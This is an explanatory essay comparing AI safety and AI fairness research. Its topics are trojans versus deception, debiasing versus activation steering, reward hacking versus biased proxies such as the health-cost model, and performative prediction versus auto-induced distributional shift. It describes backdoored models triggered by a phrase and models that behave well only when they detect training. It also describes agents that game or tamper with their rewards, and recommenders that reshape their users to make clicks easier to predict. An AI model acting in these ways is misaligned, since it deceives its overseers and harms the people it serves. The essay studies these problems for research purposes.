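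The commenters have the stronger argument. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 plus 5 is 2. A person might add the numbers and subtract 12. They could also turn the numbers into angles, 270 and 150 degrees, and add them to get 420, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Both programs give the same outputs, so a synthesiser given only inputs and outputs can return either. A circuit analyst has to find out which one the network uses, and the answer can be surprising. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small model that learned to do this kind of addition with a Fourier transform, which is related to the angle method. Casper's comparison also covers translation between programming languages, which is closer to circuit analysis because it starts from the code itself. But as he notes, both languages are already readable, unlike a network's weights, so the match is partial at most.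 His advice to borrow automated methods may still be good, because the same tool can work on different problems.

**Deception and trojans.** A trojan is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. For example, a model might write secure code except when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Safety researchers worry about deception, a similar failure that nobody plants, in which a model behaves well during training because it detects that it is being trained, then pursues other aims later. In both cases, the bad behaviour appears only after a cue that testers are unlikely to find. Casper concluded that finding and fixing deception is almost the same technical problem as finding and fixing trojans.

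A commenter objected that deception is less clear-cut than a trojan. Whether a model is deceiving anyone depends partly on the reasoning behind its behaviour, and a deceptive answer needn't look very different from an honest one, while a trojan detector looks for a marked change in behaviour when the cue appears. Casper softened the claim when he summed up his series of posts, calling the two problems very similar but not entirely equivalent. He had also said from the start that many safety researchers understood the connection and were doing good work on trojans. The match is therefore partial, and researchers had hardly overlooked it.

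One commenter on the post suggested that causal scrubbing, which a group of safety researchers published in 2022, might also duplicate earlier work. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by replacing activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable and checking whether the network still performs as before. The commenter compared it with causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts had been applying to neural networks since 2020. In causal abstraction, a simple model counts as a faithful summary of a network if intervening on a part of the simple model has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network. Both methods test an explanation by intervening, so they are similar in approach as well as subject. But the commenter had not looked closely, so the evidence supports at most a partial match.

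The most hostile reply said that reframing and reinventing ideas can be valuable. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but denied that it had been here. He said the separate vocabulary for polysemanticity and superposition had caused "generational confusion and insularity". He had found the difference in terms confusing himself, though one researcher's experience is weak evidence about a generation. Another commenter asked for a case in which someone had presented a result as new when it already existed in a named earlier paper. Most of Casper's pairs compare whole lines of research, so they don't meet that standard.

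### After the 2023 dispute

The two sides now write and meet together more often. Sharkey wrote a 2025 review with Nanda, Geiger, Casper and other researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities. They cite Saphra and Wiegreffe on the inconsistent uses of "mechanistic" and state which one they adopt. Kowalska (2025) covers the field's conceptual roots in an overview for newcomers. In August 2025 Anthropic and the company Goodfire organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the next five years of interpretability.

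Potts (2025) wrote a discussion paper for that meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, about whether the research has been useful. He doesn't discuss who was first. He thinks the research has improved models but that researchers can't yet point to a success for AI safety, and he advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are harsher, arguing in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave.

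There has been a similar dispute about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal state. AxBench reported that simple baselines steer language models better than sparse autoencoders do, and a later paper replied that sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines. The argument was good-humoured enough that in June 2026 an academic adviser of two of the AxBench researchers posted *Methodological disaster zone*, a song with one verse against sparse autoencoders and another against the causal methods his own side favours. Both sides now accept that a new method has to beat a simple one, but NLP researchers had already asked for proper baselines in probing years earlier.

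### From debiasing to steering

One of the 2023 complaints was about *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations. Yonatan Belinkov, who works on NLP interpretability, welcomed the paper but regretted that it "fails to engage with a large body of work". Some of the earlier work on representations was fairness research by people who wanted to remove gender bias.

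Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings. An embedding gives every word a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from which words occur together. They used an embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. Differences between vectors often capture a relation, so "man" minus "woman" is roughly "king" minus "queen". The same arithmetic produced the analogy in the title. The researchers generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and showed each one to ten crowd workers. For 29 of the analogies, at least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype.

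To find a gender direction, they took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and computed the single direction that explained most of the variation among the differences. Call it g and give it length 1. The gender component of a word w is then (w·g)g, and the debiased vector is

w − (w·g)g

which they rescale to length 1. They do this only for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and leave words like "mother" alone.

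Suppose a word is (3, 4) and g is (1, 0). The dot product is 3, so we subtract 3 × (1, 0) and get (0, 4). Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction instead. Adding twice the direction to (3, 4) gives (5, 4), and adding −3 times the direction gives (0, 4), the same result as removal. This is a coincidence of the starting point, as a second vector shows:

| Starting vector | Remove the direction | Steer by −3 | Steer by +2 |
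|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (5, 4) |
| (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | (3, 2) |

Removal subtracts each vector's component in that direction, leaving that component at zero. Steering shifts every vector by the same amount, so it can overshoot.

Bolukbasi and colleagues report that Ben Schmidt had already identified the bias independently and proposed removing several gender dimensions, one for each pair of words. This was a multiple discovery within research on bias, and the later paper cited the earlier work.

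Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg tested how much gender bias the debiasing had removed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, judged by the original embedding, and had a program sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing and about 50 per cent for guessing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 88.88 per cent of the time, down from 98.25 per cent before debiasing. A second debiasing method, which tried to confine gender to one coordinate during training, left somewhat less bias than the first on the clustering test (85.6 per cent) but more on the classifier test (96.53 per cent).

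For example, suppose "nurse" is (3, 4), "receptionist" is (2, 5), "captain" is (−3, −4) and "boss" is (−2, −5), where the first number represents gender. Removing gender sets the first number to zero, which leaves (0, 4), (0, 5), (0, −4) and (0, −5). The second number still separates "nurse" and "receptionist" from "captain" and "boss". In the real embedding, "nurse" stays near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a program that screens job applications could learn to use such groupings.

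Bolukbasi and colleagues had seen part of this problem. Their longer paper discusses "indirect bias", such as "receptionist" being closer to "softball" than to "football", and proposes a way to measure how much of such a similarity comes from gender. They also warned that some words with the same bias are close for good reasons, as "mathematician" and "geometry" are. Some of what Gonen and Goldberg recovered must be ordinary meaning like this, so the 92.5 per cent figure doesn't measure harm. It does show that gender information can remain when the projection is zero. Gonen and Goldberg attribute the mistake to defining bias by a word's projection on the gender direction, which measures the word's association with gender but doesn't determine it.

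Zou and colleagues work with the internal states of language models instead of fixed word vectors. They record a model's activity as it reads texts that differ in a concept such as honesty. They then find a direction for the concept with principal component analysis, which Bolukbasi and colleagues also used. They can monitor the model's states along that direction or shift them along it. Steering a model towards honesty this way raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. The researchers present the method as a way to work on safety problems such as lying and power-seeking, and also apply it to bias.

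Much of the method was therefore available in 2016, but a word in an embedding has one vector, while a language model's internal states change with every sentence and from layer to layer. Researchers still had to show that a direction found in those states could be used to change what the model writes. Others had done this before Zou and colleagues, who credit earlier work on activation steering, including a method by Alexander Turner and colleagues that steers a model using the difference between its activations for two prompts.

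Zou and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues for the finding that embeddings reflect gender bias, as an early example of meaningful structure inside a network, but not for the method of removing a direction. They trace their own approach to a school of cognitive neuroscience that explains thought by patterns across many neurons, and write that this view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". That claim seems to conflict with their own survey of earlier work, which includes several papers on concepts as directions. The survey also cites a 2022 review of probing by Belinkov, although preprints can change and some of these references may have been added after his complaint.

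The method also need not have come from fairness research. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to the word arithmetic that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues popularized in 2013, and both Bolukbasi and colleagues and Zou and colleagues cite Mikolov. Debiasing and steering may therefore have a common origin. The observation about bias counts as credited transfer and the method as a partial match, though steering is less similar to debiasing than removal is.

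The negative result has been cited less consistently. It spread quickly within fairness research. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (2021), for example, cites both the original method and the criticism, and reprints figures from the criticism. Zou and colleagues do not mention Gonen and Goldberg in their survey of related work. They do mention several papers on concept erasure, the general project of removing a concept from a model's representations, and a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and others, including Yoav Goldberg. But they summarise that study as showing that removing a probe's direction can reduce performance on some tasks, so a reader could easily miss the warning that the concept may survive the removal.

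Gonen and Goldberg's warning matters less for steering, because nobody who adds an honesty direction claims to have removed dishonesty, and researchers can judge the result by what the model then writes. It matters a good deal for erasure. If a safety team removed a "deception" direction and then measured the model along that same direction, it would find nothing, even if information about deception remained elsewhere. Gonen and Goldberg's check is easy to run and would need almost no changes. The team would train a new classifier on the remaining activity and see whether it could still tell deceptive answers from honest ones.

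## Are reward hacking and biased proxies the same problem?

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. A safety team relies on one when it removes a "deception" direction and then checks only that direction. Researchers in both fields study what goes wrong when a system pursues a proxy. In AI safety the main example is reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers intended. Ethics researchers have studied proxies that misjudge some groups of people more than others. The two problems share some mathematics, but a remedy for one can make the other worse.

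### A robot that closes its eyes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats reward hacking as a kind of accident, meaning unintended harmful behaviour. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If they reward it for cleaning up messes, it can make new ones. If they reward it for using bleach, because more cleaning normally takes more bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

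Amodei and colleagues attribute the bleach case to Goodhart's law. They list other sources of reward hacking, such as sensors that show only part of the world, bugs in complicated software, agents that tamper with whatever computes their reward, and systems that alter their own data. They argue that these cases have general causes that make a good objective hard to choose even for a careful designer, anticipating the objection that each case is just one designer's mistake.

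Two years later, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, described four ways in which a metric can come apart from the goal it stands for:

- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus noise, so anyone who picks the highest metric also tends to pick high noise.
- Extremal: the metric tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit.
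- Causal: changing the metric doesn't change the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades hasn't taught them anything.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the metric. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Statisticians know the regressional effect as regression to the mean, which is presumably where the name comes from.

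*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies these variants to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, for example, a reward model may learn to favour length. Training against it will then produce longer answers that are no better, which is the causal variant. The researchers did not expect to see the adversarial variant because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model, but they warned that later models might be.

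Researchers have since collected many examples of agents exploiting their rewards. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites the Terminal Wrench dataset, which has 3,632 recorded exploits across 331 hackable environments. Because the dataset includes only environments with a known weakness, it can't be used to estimate how often agents hack ordinary tasks.

### Cost as a proxy for need

The best-known biased proxy in AI ethics comes from American health care. Some health systems use a model to choose which patients with complex health problems get extra resources, and in 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of one such model. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain in *Measurement and Fairness* that developers of these models assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and that many developers then use the cost of care to measure need. The model only has to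 predict a patient's future costs from past ones.

But costs depend on access to care as well as on health. Suppose Ann and Ben have equally severe diabetes. Ann sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. Ben has trouble getting appointments, and his care costs $6,000. A model could predict both figures perfectly, and so pass a test against later costs, but still rank Ann ahead of Ben for extra help.

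Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 per cent of the patients the model selected were Black, but that figure means little without knowing what share of the patients it scored were Black. Their comparison of patients with similar predicted costs is stronger evidence. If cost measured need equally well for everyone, Black and white patients with the same predicted cost would have been about equally healthy, but they were not. Black patients had incurred very different costs from white patients with comparable needs, which Jacobs and Wallach attribute to structural racism.

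Jacobs and Wallach analyse the case with tools from the social sciences. Need is a construct, something nobody can observe directly and researchers have to infer from things they can observe. They divide construct validity into seven aspects, each of which raises a question about how well a measurement captures its construct:

- Face validity: do the results look plausible?
- Content validity: does the measure cover the whole construct, and nothing else?
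- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures that researchers have already validated?
- Discriminant validity: does it vary with things that it shouldn't?
- Predictive validity: does it predict related facts that did not go into it?
- Hypothesis validity: does it support interesting hypotheses about the construct?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use it?

Cost does badly on several of these. It reflects access as well as health (content), it varies with race in ways that need does not explain (discriminant), and it doesn't predict health equally well for both groups (predictive). Using it to allocate care also widens an existing disparity (consequential). Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree.

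### Goodhart and Campbell

Both lines of research have precedents in economics and psychology. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had been closely related to it. In most cases the relationship broke down. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart generalised from this, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more others will try to corrupt it and the more it will distort what it is supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell arguably made the point first.

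The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is not Goodhart's own wording. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, trace it to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. Amodei and colleagues credit Goodhart with nearly the same sentence, using "metric" instead of "measure", and do not cite Strathern in their 170 references.

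Jacobs and Wallach cite neither Goodhart nor Campbell. Their sources on validity come from psychology, education and political science, and include a 1957 paper by Jane Loevinger and a 1987 report by Samuel Messick. But they do describe how, when American school districts judged teachers by changes in their students' test scores, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. Campbell's law describes this effect, but their source for it is Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

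Other critics of AI metrics do cite the older authors. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023), which examines metrics in their social context, cites Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern together.

The cost study fits Goodhart's law less well than the bleach example does. Goodhart described a relationship that breaks down once people act on it. But cost was already a poor measure of Black patients' needs before anyone used it to choose patients.

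### One model with both problems

A simple model shows how the problems are related. Suppose each case has a true value V that we care about, and we see only a score

U = V + N

where N is noise. Let V and N be independent, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Manheim and Garrabrant use this equation for regressional Goodhart, and Jacobs and Wallach use it for measurements of a person's height, though with different letters and without fixing the variance.

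If a case scores 4, its value V and its noise N add up to 4. Since V and N have the same distribution, each accounts for half of the total on average, so the expected value is 2. Someone who picks this case for its score should expect its value to fall 2 points short. This expected loss from selecting on a proxy rises to 3 points for a case that scores 6.

Now suppose two equally large groups have the same distribution of true values, but everyone in group B scores 1 point less than they should. A member of group B who scores 4 has value and noise that add up to 5, so their expected value is 2.5. A member of group A with the same score has an expected value of 2. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same kind of difference when they compared the health of patients with equal predicted costs.

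The missing point matters more as selection gets stricter:

| Minimum score | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 24% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 1.7% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.23% | 0.02% | 11.5 |

The bias is always 1 point, but a programme that takes only the very highest scorers admits almost no one from group B. Stronger selection therefore makes both problems worse, which is the best reason to consider them together.

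Jacobs and Wallach describe the two parts of the error in terms of reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, which depends on the size of the noise. Validity, they say, is roughly like a lack of statistical bias. One respected New York teacher got 6 out of 100 from a scoring model one year and 96 the next, which is most likely a problem of reliability. The missing point in group B is a problem of validity. The difference matters because averaging enough measurements cancels out random noise but not a constant shift. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights on dating websites. Men overstate their height more often than women and by more, so collecting more profiles won't remove the error.

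As a result, a standard remedy for noise can increase the unfairness. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, since an agent may find it harder to hack all of them. Suppose we average two scores with independent noise, which halves the variance of the noise. The expected value is the score times v/(v + n), where v is the variance of the true values and n the variance of the noise. With v = 1 and n = 0.5, a member of group A who scores 4 now has an expected value of 2.67 instead of 2. But if both scores take a point from group B, a member of group B who scores 4 has an expected value of 3.33. The gap between the groups has grown from 0.5 to 0.67 because, with less noise, each point on the score corresponds to more true value, including the point taken from group B.

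The safety and ethics papers match most closely in their warnings about errors that several measures share. Amodei and colleagues point out that some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards at once. Jacobs and Wallach warn that scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending may agree only because they all use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and that this agreement would give a false sense of security.

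One correction helps with both problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a safety paper, calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat because one can "just use Bayes". In the model, this means replacing each score with its expected value. If everyone belongs to group A, the estimates become accurate on average but the ranking stays the same, since a score of 4 (worth 2) still beats a score of 3 (worth 1.5). With two groups, the ranking changes. A member of group B who scores 4 now ranks above a member of group A who scores 4.5, because their expected values are 2.5 and 2.25. But someone first has to find out that group B's scores are a point too low, which is impossible from the scores alone. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, needed data on patients' health to detect a similar gap.

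Manheim and Garrabrant came close to describing this case before the cost study appeared. Under the heading "Ignored Additional Cause", they consider a metric that depends on both the goal and another factor, X. Health-care costs fit this description if need is the goal and access to care is X. But Manheim and Garrabrant treat X as a source of extra noise or a sign that the model is too simple. They don't ask whether X might be lower for some people than for others, which is the main question for a fairness researcher.

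### What the model leaves out

In this model, higher scores always mean higher expected values, so selecting on the score never does worse than choosing at random. This depends on the error being normally distributed. Suppose instead that the error is 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 10 in the remaining one. A case that scores 3 is then almost certainly worth 3, but one that scores 10 is almost certainly worth 0, so choosing the highest score will usually yield an average case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to cases where the goal and the error aren't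 independent.

The model also assumes that nobody can change the noise, but an agent often can. Suppose an hour of work can raise either V by 0.1 or N by 1. An agent rewarded for U will spend every hour on N, and its score will rise while the true value stays the same. A bug in the reward function, such as the buffer overflow that Amodei and colleagues imagine, gives an agent an easy way to raise N.

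People also game metrics. Thomas and Uminsky describe how English hospitals in the 2000s responded to targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some made patients wait in ambulances, and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen in under four hours, but only 69 per cent of surveyed patients said they had been. Thomas and Uminsky regard reward hacking as a subset of the problems they study, though they say the term usually refers to what an algorithm does internally, while they are mainly interested in people and algorithms together.

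In the cost study, by contrast, the proxy was biased without anyone gaming it. Ben did not lower his medical bills to manipulate the model, and the model did not exploit a loophole, so a team that searched only for exploits would have missed the bias.

Finally, both the model and the usual definition of reward hacking take V as given. Under that definition, what counts is whether a system does what its designers wanted. Suppose an insurer wants to find its most expensive patients. Cost is then the goal rather than a proxy, and a model that predicts it well does what its designers intended. Ben still gets less help than Ann. Safety researchers would have no reward hacking to report, but ethics researchers could still object to the insurer's choice of goal.

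Some authors have tried to put both complaints under the heading of value alignment. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020), Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung treat unfairness as one way for a system to violate society's values. They criticise alignment researchers for often assuming that there is a single, discoverable controlling value. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi call algorithmic bias "social value misalignment" and ask who has the right to decide which values AI systems should follow. They cite the cost study as an example of health-care diagnostics that perform poorly for some groups, but leave out the choice of proxy, which is what the study has in common with reward hacking.

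### Who cites whom

The table shows which of these works each of four of the main papers cites. "Too early" means that the paper appeared before the work did.

| Citing paper | Goodhart | Campbell | Amodei and colleagues | Manheim and Garrabrant | Cost study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Yes | No | – | Too early | Too early |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | Yes | Yes | No | – | Too early |
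| Jacobs and Wallach | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Thomas and Uminsky | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The table leaves out some contact between the fields. Amodei and colleagues cite six papers on fairness, including work on discrimination in hiring and in data mining. But they cite them near the end, in a list of related problems, and don't connect fairness with reward hacking. Manheim and Garrabrant cite only seven works, none of them about fairness.

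Thomas and Uminsky do the most to connect the two lines of research. On the safety side, they cite Manheim and Garrabrant, a paper by Jessica Taylor on agents that avoid maximising a score too hard, and Victoria Krakovna's collection of reward hacking examples. They describe reward hacking without citing Amodei and colleagues, crediting later work instead. On the ethics side, they discuss a 2017 paper by Sendhil Mullainathan and Obermeyer, two of the researchers behind the cost study, which examined a model meant to predict strokes. Some of the model's best predictors, such as accidental injuries and colonoscopies, made no medical sense. They were predictive because the model was mostly picking out people who used a lot of health care.

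The connection has also been noticed from the safety side, since *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) cites Thomas and Uminsky.

By the test set out at the start, reward hacking and biased proxies are a partial match. In both, a system pursues a measure that differs from what people care about. But reward hacking requires a system that exploits the difference, while a biased proxy can do harm even if nobody exploits it. They also need different remedies, since trip wires and better-protected rewards would not have helped Ben, and a fairness audit would not stop a robot from closing its eyes.

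The case for reinvention is weak even where the ideas coincide. Amodei and colleagues could not have borrowed from a study published three years later. Jacobs and Wallach could have cited Amodei and colleagues, but they say they are bringing construct validity to computer scientists from measurement theory in the social sciences, and they cite their sources. *Concrete Problems* also borrows Goodhart's law with credit, though it does not credit Strathern. The shared idea of using several measures was already familiar in management. Thomas and Uminsky quote a 2009 *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends it because several metrics are harder to game at once.

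Researchers who worried about badly chosen objectives could be faulted for overlooking measurement theory. None of the other three papers in the table cites Loevinger or Messick, whose work was decades old by then. Researchers who evaluate AI systems have begun to use measurement theory. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework of Jacobs and Wallach to language models that grade the output of other models. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies construct validity to evaluations of AI agents. It also credits Jacobs and Wallach with demonstrating that fairness metrics "routinely" measure the wrong thing, which is too strong, since they argued from a handful of well-known examples. Applying measurement theory to AI evaluation is still useful, because a model trained on another model's grades can learn to exploit any gap between those grades and real quality.

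## Who first described systems that change the data they learn from?

A model can change the data that it later learns from. If police patrol where a model predicts crime, they record more crime there, and those records are then used to retrain the model. Between 2017 and 2020, fairness researchers, learning theorists and safety researchers all published work on this kind of feedback. The theorists cited the fairness papers, while the main safety paper cited neither group. None of the three groups was the first to notice the problem, but only the safety researchers asked whether a learner might gain by making its future data easier to predict.

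### Patrols and loans

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated police in Oakland using PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, to look for drug crime. In the simulation, the program kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the true crime rates. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues set out to prove why this happened.

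Their model represents crime records as red and black balls in an urn. A city has one police officer and two districts, A (red) and B (black). Each day the officer draws a ball to decide where to patrol, then puts it back. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. Patrols therefore follow recorded crime, and only crimes in the district she visits can be added to the records.

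If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose probabilities depend only on the starting number of balls of each colour. If there is one of each at the start, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The officer never learns that the districts have the same crime rate, because the district she visits more often has more records.

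Unequal crime rates make things worse. If the rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the officer ends up going only to B. We can see why by imagining a police force that plans each month's 1,000 patrols from the previous month's records alone. It starts with 500 patrols in each district and finds 50 crimes in A and 55 in B, so it sends 47.6 per cent of the next month's patrols to A. After 10 months A gets 28 per cent of the patrols, and after 50 months less than 1 per cent. The urn keeps the old records, which slows the shift, but the end result is the same.

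As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each area's records in proportion to its share of patrols. If A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and both crime rates are 10 per cent, the police record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's leaves 9 for each. The researchers tried this in a simulation of the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, where the correct share of patrols for the first district was 56.7 per cent. The urn model sent every patrol there without the correction, but came close to the correct share with it. Including crimes that residents report reduces the feedback but doesn't remove it. All of this assumes that officers find crime at the true rate everywhere, and the researchers warn that their remedy might not work otherwise.

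In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied lending, where decisions change people as well as records. In their simulation, borrowers gain 75 points on their credit score if they repay a loan and lose 150 if they default, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. An unconstrained bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only to people whose chance of repayment is above 80 per cent, so its borrowers' scores rise on average.

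Now suppose a regulator requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group, a rule known as demographic parity. To comply, the bank may have to lend to people in the lower-scoring group who have, for example, a 60 per cent chance of repaying, and whose credit scores fall by 15 points on average as a result. Using American credit scores from 2003, Liu and colleagues found that the rule lowered the Black group's average score. The rule did not lower it when a default cost the bank ten times what it earned on a repaid loan, because the bank then lent more cautiously.

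This model includes only half of the feedback loop. The bank's decisions change the population, but the model covers a single round, and nothing in it learns from the new scores. Liu and colleagues cite the policing paper and call it "rather different" from their own work.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a more general theory in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

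Ordinary learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a data point and ℓ measures how badly the model does on it.

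Suppose an outcome averages 10 + 0.5 times the forecast. A forecaster who starts at 0 observes an average of 10 and changes her forecast to 10. The average then rises to 15, so she forecasts 15, and after that 17.5. Her forecasts approach 20, which needs no revision because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

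Retraining doesn't always converge. If the outcome averaged 10 + 1.5 times the forecast, the forecasts would go from 0 to 10, 25 and 47.5 and keep growing. Forecasts can also swing back and forth. If everyone avoids a road that an app predicts will be busy, the road is empty, so the app then predicts an empty road and everyone returns. The paper's main theorem is that retraining converges if the loss is sufficiently well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. For a forecaster who predicts an average and minimises squared error, the average outcome has to change by less than the forecast does, so retraining converges with a multiplier of 0.5 but not with 1.5.

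A stable model is not always the best one. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, while the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ.

| | Forecast | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the coin's bias, but its error is lower because the exaggeration pushes the coin further from 50–50, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for minimising performative risk directly.

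### A learner with something to gain

The optimal model in the coin example is the one that worries safety researchers. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in the data that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. A recommender that has to predict clicks can improve by making better predictions, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. They regard the second as a form of cheating, but stress that such shifts can also be good. For example, a collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts.

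"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner wouldn't learn it even with unlimited training. For instance, a recommender that looks only at the next click can't learn that driving some users away today will make its task easier next month. The danger the paper describes is that an engineer changes the training method for an unrelated reason and accidentally reveals the incentive.

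To test this, Krueger and colleagues built two very small tasks. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest immediate error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and is trivial to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but reduces later error.

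The other task is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −½. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should defect.

With ordinary training, learners almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners then failed both tasks, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner's own training still pushed it towards defecting, but steady cooperators scored better than steady defectors, so population-based training kept copying cooperators.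 A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of its recommender scores best would apply similar pressure.

The failure can also occur without this kind of selection. When the researchers gave Q-learning, a standard learning method, a special starting point and no outer process, it failed the second task in 10 of 30 runs. From an ordinary start it never failed, because it always learned to defect.

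The last experiment simulated a news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing people an article increases their interest in that type, and users who like what they see come back more often. Some shift in the audience and its interests is therefore built in, and the experiment tested only whether population-based training makes it larger. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but their users' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Below 60 per cent accuracy, however, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, so only fairly good recommenders seemed able to exploit the incentive.

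Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of any change a learner makes goes to another learner. This worked well in the two small tasks but not in the news simulation. They call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", so it shows how a recommender could come to change its audience but not whether any real one does.

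### How much the definitions share

The policing urn fits the theory of performative prediction. Suppose a model forecasts the share of crime records that will come from district A, and police assign patrols to match the forecast. If districts A and B have equal crime rates and A gets 70 per cent of patrols, 70 per cent of the records come from A. The forecast is exactly right, so the model is stable, and the same is true of any other share. If B's crime rate is slightly higher, retraining leads to a stable model that sends no patrols to A. That model predicts the records perfectly but is badly wrong about crime. Stability therefore isn't evidence that a model is fair, or even that it is accurate about what the police want to know.

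The incentive that worries the safety researchers also exists in the urn model. Records are easiest to predict when they all come from one district, so a learner rewarded for predicting them would do best by sending every patrol to the same place. Ensign and colleagues don't discuss this incentive, and their model reaches the same outcome without it, just by accumulating records.

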